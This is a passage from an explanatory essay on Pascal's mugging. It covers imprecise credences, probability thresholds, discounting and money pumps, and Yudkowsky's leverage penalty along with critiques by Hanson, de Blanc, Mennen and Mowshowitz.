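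This objection applies to zero as well. A person who always used zero for the range from 0 to 1 in 900 million would pay nothing for a ticket worth $1 billion if the event occurred, and would accept one cent to promise someone else $1 billion if it occurred. Vague evidence doesn't support such extreme prices.

The other fixed rules have the same problem as a universal minimum probability. Suppose there were a trillion claims like the mugger's, each with this range, and at most one could be true. Their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but the midpoints would add up to more than 500 and the highest values to more than 1,000. Using zero for every claim avoids totals above 1, but a person who was certain that one of the claims was true would be treating them all as false.

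#### Elga's conclusion and some replies

Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences, though the same evidence might allow more than one precise credence. He considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is that refusing Bet A should narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, so that Bet B looks attractive. But by the same reasoning, people who put on a rain poncho should become more confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Another is that a person who refuses Bet A should plan to accept Bet B and stick to that plan. Elga replies that Bet B pays the same whether or not the person has refused Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

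Bradley and Steele (2014) dispute this in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that at least one theory of imprecise credences satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle.

If Elga is right, Pascal can't defend zero as one value in a range, because he shouldn't have a range. He would need a precise credence of zero, which no evidence could ever raise. Clatterbuck agrees that reducing one's actual credence to zero would be foolish, and claims only that Pascal may treat the probability as zero when he decides.

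#### Moss's permissive view

Clatterbuck draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss to explain how someone can treat a probability as zero without believing that it is. On Moss's view, a person with an imprecise credence has to act as if one value in the range were correct, but has considerable freedom in choosing it. The choice can depend on practical considerations, and it can change between situations even if the evidence doesn't. Lennertz compares this to assuming a frictionless surface in a physics problem. A physicist can make that assumption without believing it, and drop it when designing a car.

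Moss's view permits Pascal to act as if the chance that the mugger is telling the truth were zero, provided that zero is in his range of probabilities, but it equally permits him to act as if the chance were higher. It also seems to allow someone to refuse Bet A by acting on 70% and then refuse Bet B by acting on 30%. The view explains how rounding down can be rational, but Pascal still needs a practical reason to choose zero.

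### A billion missiles

An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people each have a missile that might knock it off course. Each missile has an independent chance of one in a billion. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile hits is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

Clatterbuck takes this example from Richard Chappell and Petra Kosonen. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, each person will see only the downside of firing, so nobody will fire and everyone will die.

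Each missile is a good investment. With 8 billion people on Earth, a single missile fired alone would save an average of 8 lives. The last of the billion would still save about 3, because there is a 37% chance that all the others will miss.

The threshold also makes the decision depend on who owns the missiles. A commander with 11 of them would have a chance of just over 1 in 100 million and could take it into account, but 11 people with one missile each could not. The same problem arises with everyday risks, such as not wearing a seat belt or not looking both ways before crossing a road. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing once without looking carries an 8-in-a-million risk of injury, but someone who did it every day for 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of being hurt.

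One solution is to judge everyone's choices together. Clatterbuck reports that Kosonen considers a rule under which nobody should ignore an outcome if its total probability, over all the people facing the choice, is above the threshold. Under this rule, all the missile owners should fire. People may still ignore the mugger, because his powers are either real or not, so the chance that at least one person gets the happy days stays tiny however many people meet him and pay. But the rule makes each person's decision depend on how many others face the same choice, which a missile owner acting alone may not know.

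A threshold causes problems even when only one person is involved. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude a possibility become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one. Clatterbuck gives the example of someone choosing between two free missile launchers, one with a 1-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with a 1-in-2-billion chance. Someone who rounds both chances down to zero has no reason to prefer the better launcher. If they use the original probabilities to choose, they could equally well have used them to decide whether to fire at all.

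#### Why known chances are different

None of this counts against Clatterbuck's argument, because the example specifies the chance of a hit. Each missile might, for instance, be equally likely to pass through any part of a region a billion times the size of the asteroid. The evidence would then clearly distinguish one in a billion from zero, so poor evidence would be no reason to hold fire. Only a rule of ignoring probabilities below a certain size would lead to holding fire.

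Her argument also gives no reason to ignore a small probability that is known exactly. Suppose a trustworthy stranger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises him 10¹⁸ happy days if a fair coin lands heads 53 times in a row. The offer is worth about 111 days in expectation, slightly more than the mugger's. Pascal can ignore it under Monton's threshold, but if poor evidence is his only reason for ignoring small probabilities, he should hand over his wallet. Clatterbuck leaves open whether people should ever round known chances down to zero.

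#### When the chance of a hit is uncertain

Suppose that the evidence puts the chance of a hit between 0 and 1 in 900 million, and that a missile costs as much as saving one life by other means. Firing is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 8 billion. Most of the range is above that threshold, but a person who treats the chance as zero will not fire.

Clatterbuck says this sort of case casts the most doubt on rounding down. She answers using Moss's view. Underestimating the probability could mean losing an opportunity to save the world, while overestimating it only wastes a missile, so people have strong reasons to act on a higher value.

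That advice is sensible for asteroids, but it seems to require Pascal to act on a high probability and pay the mugger. He could lose 10¹⁸ happy days by underestimating the probability that the mugger will keep his promise, but only a wallet by overestimating it. If the stakes determine which probability to use, they will weigh against using zero whenever the possible gain is vast and the possible loss is small. To justify keeping his wallet, Pascal has to find a similarly large consideration against paying.

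#### When a missile might backfire

Clatterbuck finds rounding down more defensible when there are remote dangers as well as remote benefits. For example, she imagines a chance of roughly 1 in 5 billion that terrorists will steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid toward Earth. Errors in either direction could now be disastrous.

Suppose the chance of a backfire also lies between 0 and 1 in 900 million, and a backfire would kill as many people as a hit would save. The table shows the net lives saved by firing, after subtracting one life for the cost of the missile.

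| Value used for each chance | No risk of backfire | Equal range for backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −1 |
| Midpoint | +3.4 | −1 |
| Highest | +7.9 | −1 |
| Any value, chosen separately | −1 to +7.9 | −9.9 to +7.9 |

With no risk of a backfire, only zero among the three fixed values ruled out firing. Once that risk is included, all three rule it out because the possible gains and losses cancel, and rounding down to zero gives the same answer with less work.

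That argument depends mostly on the symmetry, though, and Clatterbuck's rough figures are not symmetrical. With a 1-in-a-billion chance of a hit and a 1-in-5-billion chance of a backfire, firing would save 8 − 1.6 − 1 = 5.4 lives on average, and a person who rounds both chances down to zero would forgo that gain. But if the chance of a hit is five times lower, the gain disappears and only the cost of the missile is left. Ignoring both chances seems reasonable when the evidence doesn't support even a guess about which is more likely. If the evidence does support a guess, a correction toward the prior would reduce both figures without discarding the difference between them.

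For Pascal, this means that poor evidence about the mugger's honesty isn't enough to justify treating the probability as zero. He must also be unable to tell whether handing over his wallet is more likely to gain him a vast reward or lose him one. The mugger has described one such reward and nobody has described the others, but this favors paying only slightly, if at all, because a liar would have told the same story.

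### Cycles and money pumps

Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities also needs an exact procedure for doing so. Kosonen examines several. The simplest, naive discounting, removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Its results depend on how finely a person divides the outcomes. As Clatterbuck notes, a driver who counted an accident in each inch of a journey as a separate outcome could ignore them all.

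Tail discounting, a more sophisticated method, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and trims only the extremes. Suppose a lottery has a billion equally likely tickets, which pay $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $1 billion. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, naive discounting removes every outcome and leaves nothing to evaluate. Tail discounting instead uses the probability of winning *at least* a given amount. The chance of winning at least as much as the tenth-highest prize is exactly 1 in 100 million, so the procedure replaces the nine highest prizes with the tenth. This lowers the expected value of about $500 million by less than a millionth of a dollar.

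But the philosopher Pietro Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every precise procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the standard theory or leads to cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The missiles can illustrate both. Suppose a commander can fire none, 6 or 12, at a small cost for each, and ignores any *difference* in probability below 1 in 100 million:

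- Firing none is better than firing 6, because the extra 6-in-a-billion chance of success is too small to count.
- Firing 6 is better than firing 12, for the same reason.
- Firing 12 is better than firing none, because a 12-in-a-billion chance is large enough to count.

Whichever option the commander chooses, they would prefer another. The commander could break the cycle by always measuring the chance of success against firing no missiles. Ten missiles would then count for nothing and 11 would count in full. If the asteroid threatened 10²⁷ future lives, adding an eleventh missile would raise the counted value from zero to about 10¹⁹ lives. Under this rule, the commander should sacrifice all 8 billion people alive to get the eleventh missile, although it raises the chance of success by only one in a billion. Tail discounting can't produce a cycle, because it gives every option a single value,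 but it has the same kind of fault.

#### Kosonen's money pump

Kosonen adds that ignoring small probabilities violates a principle called Independence. Under this principle, a person who prefers one prospect to another should still prefer it when they have only some chance, such as 1 in 20, of receiving whichever one they choose. People who violate Independence may be open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

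One could apply the same threshold to a case in which Ann has a 1-in-20 chance of receiving a ticket that has a 1-in-10-million chance of paying $1 billion.

1. Ann's overall chance of winning the $1 billion is 1 in 200 million, so she ignores it. She pays 10 cents to receive $10 instead of the ticket if the draw goes her way.
2. If the draw does go her way, the ticket's chance is 1 in 10 million, which is above her threshold. The ticket is now worth $100 to her, so she gives up the $10 and another $1 to get it back.

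If the draw goes in Ann's favor, she ends up with the ticket she would have had anyway, but is $1.10 poorer. Otherwise she loses 10 cents. Kosonen regards this kind of money pump as a difficult challenge, and considers whether people could protect themselves by making a plan and keeping to it. Elga's objection to plans in the two-bet case would apply here too.

#### When the threshold comes from the evidence

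Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't escape the dilemma. A threshold based on evidence varies in this way, and the limits on how finely evidence can distinguish chances easily produce cyclic preferences. With coarse enough evidence, a person might be unable to distinguish a chance of zero from 6 in a billion, or 6 in a billion from 12 in a billion, but still be able to distinguish zero from 12 in a billion. Treating indistinguishable chances as equal then gives the commander's three preferences.

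However, a person who uses one value consistently can avoid this particular cycle. If the commander doesn't know each missile's chance but assumes it is zero throughout, firing none is best, then 6, then 12. If the commander assumes a high enough value throughout, the order reverses. Similarly, suppose Ann knows only that her ticket's chance of winning is between 0 and 1 in 5 million. The draw doesn't change the quality of her evidence about the ticket. If she uses zero before and after the draw, she will prefer the $10 both times and never buy the ticket back.

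Clatterbuck suggests that someone who has treated a probability as zero in one decision may stop doing so in another, for instance to compare two missile launchers. This flexibility makes rounding down more sensible in each case, but a person who switches in the middle of a series of trades can lose money just as Ann did. Using the same value for the probability throughout prevents the loss, but Elga thinks vague evidence can't justify such a strict rule.

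#### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a case in which all the probabilities are known. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

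Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for evaluating small chances of large rewards must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. A timid theory sometimes permits people to turn down a larger reward, however much larger, because it is slightly less likely. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

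A fixed threshold can make someone timid. With Monton's figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, the person would accept about 35,200 exchanges and refuse the next, even though the new ticket would be almost as likely to pay out and would pay ten times as much. The refusal also comes far too late, because by then the person's ticket has only about a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of paying out.

Clatterbuck's argument gives no reason to refuse any of the exchanges, because the person knows every probability exactly. Someone who ignores only poorly supported probabilities, and otherwise maximizes an expected value with no upper limit, would make all 50,000 of them.

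## Applying a leverage penalty to claims of vast impact

In Bostrom's story, Pascal sets his credence that the mugger will deliver at 10⁻¹⁶ before he hears the size of the reward, so the mugger can double the offer's expected value by doubling the promised reward. If Pascal's credence halved every time the promised reward doubled, a bigger promise would not raise the expected value. Whether his credence should fall that fast depends on which prior he should have.

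### Stakes that outgrow a complexity penalty

A universal prior halves a story's probability with every extra bit needed to describe it. This complexity penalty may be enough for promises of moderate size. Sixty bits cancel a promise of 10¹⁸, and 332 bits cancel a googol (10¹⁰⁰). In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky allows that a being who runs our world as a simulation might take more than 332 bits to describe. But the mugger's story would have to be more than a googol bits long to cancel a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol zeros, and the word "googolplex" adds very little to the story's length.

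Yudkowsky's 2007 post on Pascal's mugging uses arrows to write even larger numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion layers high. The mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people otherwise.

Suppose the mugger's story takes 300 bits, and each extra layer in a tower of 3s costs one more bit:

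| Lives promised | Prior probability | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑↑3 | 6 × 10⁻⁹² | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| 3↑↑4 | 3 × 10⁻⁹² | a number with 3.6 trillion digits |
| 3↑↑5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹² | a number whose digit count has 3.6 trillion digits |

Here, more computation makes the problem worse. A reasoner who stopped after the first row would ignore the mugger, but one who continued to the second would find that the mugger outweighed every ordinary concern, and the third row would make the second look trivial.

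Yudkowsky argues that the mugger's threat need not be cancelled out by the opposite possibility, that he kills people only if he gets his five dollars. Nothing forces the two probabilities to be exactly equal, and with stakes this large, even the slightest difference between them would outweigh every other consideration.

The 2007 post also considers a penalty on hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also favour the idea that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because such a universe takes less memory to compute.

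### De Blanc's proof

The table might seem to depend on a contrived story, but the mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the problem is general. He imagines an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. It has tried a finite set of inputs and considers every computable rule that fits the results. Each rule has a probability above zero, and some computable function sets a floor under these probabilities. The agent's utility function is computable and has no upper limit. De Blanc shows that the expected utility of trying a new input is undefined:

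1. List all possible programs, and let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs produces for the new input, leaving out programs that never finish. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that finishes, construct a rule that fits all the agent's data but gives the new input an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the program's output.
3. Calculate the floor under that rule's probability, and divide 1 by it. The result is a computable function, so B exceeds it infinitely often.
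4. Whenever that happens, the rule's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. The expected utility therefore contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, and a sum like that never settles down.

So the sum has no correct value to compare an estimate with. An agent with more computation would add more terms without getting closer to a result.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the 2007 proof to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about the whole sequence of its perceptions. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and if there is no lower limit either, it is always undefined. De Blanc calls the assumption that the agent cares about its perceptions philosophically questionable, because it is like a person caring about how they perceive their family instead of about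 the family itself.

The agent could avoid this problem by considering fewer hypotheses or by having a utility function that no computer can calculate. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to limit utility, which guarantees that the sum converges. Researchers working on idealized agents still need a restriction of this kind. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes Hutter's agent AIXI to other goals, but requires the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In one example, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

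However, limiting utility changes what the agent wants. A commenter on the 2007 post proposed replacing every utility u with u/(u + 1), which never reaches 1 and keeps outcomes in the same order, but can change the order of gambles. On the original scale, an even chance of 3 or nothing has an expected utility of 1.5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 1. On the new scale, the gamble's expected utility is 0.375 and the certain outcome's is 0.5, so the preference reverses.

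### Hanson's counting argument

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different solution, which was to keep the utilities unchanged and assume that the fate of very many people has little connection with what any random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky recognized the strength of this argument only when another commenter, Michael Vassar, remarked that it was easy to prove. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives.

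The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose M people exist and k of them each have sole control over the fate of N people. If nobody's fate is in the hands of more than one person, these groups don't overlap, so

kN ≤ M, and therefore k/M ≤ 1/N

A person picked at random has at most a 1-in-N chance of being in control of N people, however large the total population is. Yudkowsky's looser version allows up to ten people to share responsibility for a decision and up to ten such decisions to affect each person, which raises the limit to 100/N.

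The leverage penalty assigns a probability of about 1/N, before any evidence comes in, to the claim that N lives depend on one person's choice. The expected number of lives at stake is then about one, whether N is a thousand or 3↑↑↑3.

#### Days and paperclips

Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal, so a penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't apply. But Yudkowsky also states the argument in terms of points in any finite network of causes and effects, and those points could be days. If Pascal is going to live for 10¹⁸ days, a day picked at random from his life has a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance of being the one on which all the others depend.

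The argument is harder to apply to things that have no point of view. Suppose the mugger promises 3↑↑↑3 paperclips to an agent that values only paperclips. The agent could never have found itself to be a paperclip, so its being the one to decide is not obviously surprising. A penalty that counts paperclips as points in the network would still apply, but it is less clear why the agent should think of itself as a random pick from a collection made up almost entirely of paperclips.

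### How much evidence the penalty demands

The penalty may seem to forbid anyone from believing that they are important. Yudkowsky tests this on humanity. About 10¹¹ people have lived on Earth so far, each for no more than a century or so. If there are no aliens and civilization spreads to every galaxy it can reach, the future might contain something like 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The people of early Earth would then have decided whether all of it happened. With an allowance for as many as ten decisive moments, the prior probability of being one of them is

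10 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

This number is far smaller than Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶, but ordinary evidence can overcome it. Since 10⁶⁸ is about 2²²⁶, overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, as much as the outcomes of 226 fair coin tosses would provide. Human eyes send the brain about a megabit every second. Much of that data is repetitive and irrelevant to the question, but few of the 10⁸⁰ centuries would contain the experience of looking around an ordinary room on Earth.

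Being important even by human standards adds little to the improbability. If 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the future, the chance that a given human is one of them is 1 in 10 million, which takes another 23 bits of evidence to overcome. So most of the improbability comes from being an early human, and few people doubt that they are one.

People who seem to live on early Earth might be in a simulation, and probably are if later civilizations run 10²⁰ simulations of early Earth for every real one. Even then, the average share of the future for each person who seems to live there would fall only from 10⁶⁹ centuries of life to 10⁴⁹.

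#### The sky opens

The main difficulty arises with much larger numbers. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and his victim refuses because the prior probability is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and appears in the gap, seated at a keyboard. The victim still refuses, because believing the claim would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than any human brain could take in. Yudkowsky puts the strongest evidence a person could receive in a century at a likelihood ratio of 10 to the power 10²⁶. (His assumptions, a megabit a second with a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, give about 10 to the power 4 × 10¹⁶.) Both figures are far smaller than a googolplex.

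A few days later, the victim's colleague at a physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. The victim tells her the equations must be wrong, because otherwise people on Earth would have too much influence.

The penalty doesn't strictly require this absurd way of doing physics. It applies to a person's position in the universe, and the equations could be true even if the colleague isn't where she thinks she is. In a universe of a googolplex people, some would have the same experiences as her by hallucination or accident, and they might vastly outnumber the few whose choices really determined everyone's fate. She could accept the equations but doubt that she was one of those few. Yudkowsky summarizes this as a consistency requirement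 that a person's experiences be at least as rare as the influence they claim.

#### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky later noticed that the victim should pay anyway. Suppose the victim would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance that morning to seeing the sky open, whereas the sight is to be expected if the mugger is telling the truth. The likelihood ratio is then at least 10⁹, and the probability that the mugger will save N people rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N:

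10⁹/N × N = 10⁹ lives

The mugger's offer is worth a billion lives for five dollars. That value depends on the strength of his evidence, and it would be the same if he had named a larger number.

Yudkowsky finds this better than ignoring a hole in the sky, but suspiciously clever. The victim hands over the money while claiming to be almost certain that it will do no good.

### Why the complexity penalty is still needed

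With only a leverage penalty, the victim should pay the mugger five dollars even if the mugger doesn't open the sky as evidence. A bare claim to save N lives has a probability of 1/N, so it saves one life on average, which is well worth five dollars. Yudkowsky's victim haggles and pays a penny for a promise to save N/500 lives. That promise has a probability of 500/N, so it also saves one life on average.

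The number of such claims is also unlimited. A story about N people adds one life to the total, a story about N + 1 people adds another, and the total grows without bound.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. If a story takes c bits to state and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of L, then for large N

probability ≈ 2⁻ᶜ × (1/N) × L

expected lives = N × probability ≈ 2⁻ᶜ × L

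N still cancels, but each story now contributes only 2⁻ᶜ lives before the evidence is considered. Under a universal prior, these contributions add up to at most 1, so the sum converges. After an observation, the total is at most 1 divided by the probability the reasoner had given that observation. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this prior because the theorem assumes that some computable function gives a positive lower bound on the probabilities, and no computable function does so when probabilities fall as fast as the stakes grow.

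The complexity penalty can greatly affect the victim's decision. Suppose other charities can save a life for $5,000, so five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by paying.

| Likelihood ratio | Leverage penalty alone | With 40 bits of complexity | With 332 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 10⁶ | 1 million | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹⁴ |
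| 10⁹ | 1 billion | 0.0009 | 10⁻⁹¹ |
| 10¹² | 1 trillion | 0.9 | 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 9 × 10⁸⁷ | about 1 |

If the story takes 40 bits, evidence of a billion to one makes the offer almost exactly break even. If it takes 332 bits, the victim should refuse even after seeing the sky open, unless that sight is much stronger evidence than a billion to one. But a human brain can take in 332 bits of evidence, so strong enough evidence could still make the offer worth accepting. The victim would not need the googol bits required to believe the mugger, because N cancels.

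#### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky asks what kind of reality would make the combined prior literally correct. He imagines that every possible universe exists, that simpler ones have a larger share of existence, and that each universe divides its share equally among its parts. A person in a universe of 3↑↑↑3 parts would then have almost no existence. He calls this existence "magical reality fluid", a deliberately bad name meant to show that he is confused about it. The scheme works only if universes are finite or there is some way to divide a finite share among infinitely many parts.

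He calls the proposal recent and weak, and the problem wide open. Hanson agreed in the comments that the penalty seemed to deal with the basic difficulty, but expected people to invent new scenarios that would upset it.

### Where estimation error comes back in

The leverage penalty makes a probability small without implying that it is unreliable. The penalty would be just as large if someone knew exactly how many people existed and how few of them were in control. An agent with unlimited computation would also get the same result, because it would still be impossible for most of the M people to each have sole control over N others.

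But once N cancels, the value of the offer depends entirely on 2⁻ᶜ and L, and a reasoner can be badly wrong about both. Even with unlimited computation, 2⁻ᶜ could vary by a factor of a billion depending on which computer is used to define the universal prior.

The likelihood ratio is also uncertain, because the victim doesn't know how often people hallucinate something as strange as the sky opening. The victim chose a billion to one by judging that people almost never see this, and very few do report it. But if one person in a million has an experience that strange on a given day, the ratio is about a million to one, and the offer is worth a thousandth as much. The victim couldn't find the true rate by thinking harder, but might find it in medical records.

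This error affects whether the victim should pay only when the offer is close to break-even. With 40 bits of complexity, a claim with no supporting evidence is worth about a billionth of the five dollars, so the victim could misjudge the evidence by a factor of a million and still be right to refuse. If the evidence favored the claim by a billion to one, a tenfold error would be enough to change the answer.

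#### Combining the penalty with a correction

Pascal might try to use a leverage penalty as the prior in the correction formula that Russell derives, which raises the prior mean to the power 1 − w and the estimate to the power w. Suppose the prior mean is a/N, where a allows for the story's complexity, and his own estimate stays at e whatever the mugger promises. The value of the offer is then

N × (a/N)¹⁻ʷ × eʷ = a¹⁻ʷ × eʷ × Nʷ

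This still grows without limit as N grows. With w at 4/13, as in Russell's example, the mugger has to promise about ten times as much to double the offer's value, but he can always promise more. In the table, a is one in a million and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁶. The last column instead shows the result of updating the same prior on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Happy days promised | Value by the correction formula | Value with a likelihood ratio of 10 |
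|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.4 | 0.00001 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.00001 |

If Pascal uses the formula, he keeps his wallet at 10¹⁸ days but gives it up at 10³⁰. The formula treats his estimate as a measurement that is typically off by the same number of orders of magnitude, whatever N is. As N grows, the prior falls further below the estimate, and the formula treats the widening gap as stronger evidence for the mugger. But Pascal's only evidence is the sight of a pale man in dark clothes, and it doesn't become stronger when the man names a bigger number.

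If the strength of his evidence has a limit, the offer can never be worth more than *a* times that limit. He could get the same protection by lowering his estimate in proportion to *N* as well. The powers of *N* would then cancel, but he would have to make the estimate after hearing the promise.

### Whether anyone really holds such low credences

Alex Mennen argues that the leverage penalty isn't why people refuse to pay. Suppose the mugger opens the sky, then adds that an unlikely claim X is true if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives. If a stranger then offered the victim good odds on X, most people would be tempted to bet. But someone who gave the mugger's story a probability of 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 would treat the tip as worthless, since it applies only if the story is true. Mennen concludes that people who would take the bet don't have a leverage prior after seeing the sky open.

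Mennen argues that the probability people give the mugger now must reflect how they would respond to future evidence. If a person thinks there is a 10⁻¹² chance of seeing the sky open, and would then give the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of honesty, they should already believe the mugger with a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Yudkowsky's defence is that people with limited computation can revise a prior when they see the evidence, just as his mathematician revised a credence in a theorem after seeing a lemma. Mennen replies that the mathematician only needed to think of the lemma, and that anyone who has thought through the sky opening has already done the relevant computation without seeing it happen.

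This objection seems right about what people believe, but it doesn't settle what they ought to believe. A reasoner who accepted the counting argument could consistently refuse the bet on X. Yudkowsky doesn't want to be that reasoner, which suggests he doesn't fully accept his own solution.

Mennen thinks the real explanation is that people don't value lives in proportion to their number. Almost everyone would choose a certain future of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives over a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has ten times the expected number of lives. A leverage penalty can't explain that preference, because none of the probabilities is tiny.

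### Whether the counting argument is sound

Mennen's second criticism concerns an ideal reasoner. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 exact copies of a person, and a powerful being approaches one of them and will kill the rest unless that copy pays. All the copies reason alike, so each is in effect choosing a policy for everybody. It doesn't matter which copy the being approaches, so there is no unlikely coincidence for the penalty to discount, and a policy of paying would save almost everyone.

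Critics answered that a world with just as many copies but no powerful beings, only ordinary liars, is much more likely. If one copy in 10 billion met a liar, a policy of paying would cost 3↑↑↑3 × 10⁻¹⁰ copies five dollars each. This loss would outweigh the remote chance of saving everyone, which brings back the leverage penalty.

In *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen accepts this point but considers further possibilities. There may be (3↑↑↑3)² copies, of whom 3↑↑↑3 meet an honest being who controls 3↑↑↑3 others, which favours paying. Or there may be equally many copies and only liars, which favours refusing, and so on with ever larger populations. Mennen compares this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which has no value, though it seems to come to 0 or 1 depending on how one groups the terms.

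The dispute is over how a person should reason about being one of many. Suppose there is an even chance that one person exists or that two do, and everyone may bet on which. Someone who wants the best total result should bet on two people at odds of up to 2 to 1, because two people would collect the winnings. This amounts to weighting each universe in proportion to its population. If N people exist, the weight of N cancels the 1/N chance of being the one in control. The penalty then has to come from comparing that universe with other large universes full of liars, and Mennen argues that this comparison gives no definite probability if the expected population is infinite.

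The trouble would disappear if the importance of all lives in the universe had a fixed total, like the shares in Yudkowsky's picture. Suppose the victim believes their share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The mugger can control at most the whole, which is 10¹⁰⁰ times that share. For the other lives to be 3↑↑↑3 times as important as the victim, the victim's share would have to be almost zero, and the victim may give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But Mennen sees no strong reason to believe that reality has such shares, and finds it wrong to care less about some people because of a measure that someone made up.

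#### A policy for dealing with muggers

Zvi Mowshowitz would also refuse in the alley and pay after the sky opens, but he doesn't think the probability has to be tiny. Robbers carry guns because people give money to robbers with guns. If people paid anyone who pointed a banana at them, robbers would carry bananas. Similarly, a person who pays for large promises invites people to make them. Once the mugger has opened the sky, though, he has shown that he could get five dollars far more easily than by lying, so paying him doesn't encourage ordinary frauds.

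Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty a crude hack and would replace it with two rules: don't reward people for saying larger numbers, and remember that most people who claim enormous influence don't have it.

Refusing to pay, so as not to encourage fraud, is hard to fault as advice for Pascal. But if the mugger has even a one-in-a-googol chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, the harm from encouraging every fraud on Earth is trivial by comparison. Yudkowsky made this objection, and Mowshowitz replied partly by accepting that the probability is extremely low before any evidence. The policy also works only against people. It doesn't help a reasoner who thinks of a vast possibility alone, because there is nobody to deter, and de Blanc's proof doesn't depend on there being a mugger.

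### The charge of fitting beliefs to a decision

Critics often object that the penalty lowers a probability because its consequences are inconvenient, when a probability should describe the world. Yudkowsky does sometimes argue from consequences in this way. When his mugger asks whether he really considers the claim that improbable, he answers that he must, since he isn't paying and his expected utilities wouldn't converge otherwise.

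The charge is weaker against Hanson's argument, which would apply even if nobody had ever worried about muggers. If one person in a million holds a button that affects everyone, a random person has a one-in-a-million chance of holding it. The charge is stronger in cases where this counting doesn't work, such as those involving paperclips, infinite universes or a reasoner who isn't a random member of any population. Someone who applies the penalty in those cases needs another reason for it.

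Some people accept the charge but still defend the prior. They start from Beckstead and Thomas's choice between timid, reckless and non-transitive theories. With a leverage penalty, a person can hold a reckless theory and rarely act recklessly, because the opportunities that would call for it are too improbable. Voting would still be reasonable, because in a close election among N voters, a 1-in-N chance of deciding a result that matters to N people is worth having.

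They add that everyone already relies on a prior they can't justify, and that a leverage penalty is one more assumption of the same kind. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely at the start, those 99 heads are no evidence about the next toss, which is still as likely to be tails as heads. To learn from the record, a person must first assume that simple patterns are more likely. Nobody can prove this from experience without already assuming it, but people accept it because they couldn't get by otherwise.

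The comparison is only partly convincing. Many other priors would also let a person learn from a coin, so usefulness alone is no reason to choose one over another. Some defenders give every infinite outcome a probability of exactly zero. That probability could never rise, as one of 10⁻⁶⁸ could, even if physicists found good evidence that humanity could create infinitely many happy lives.

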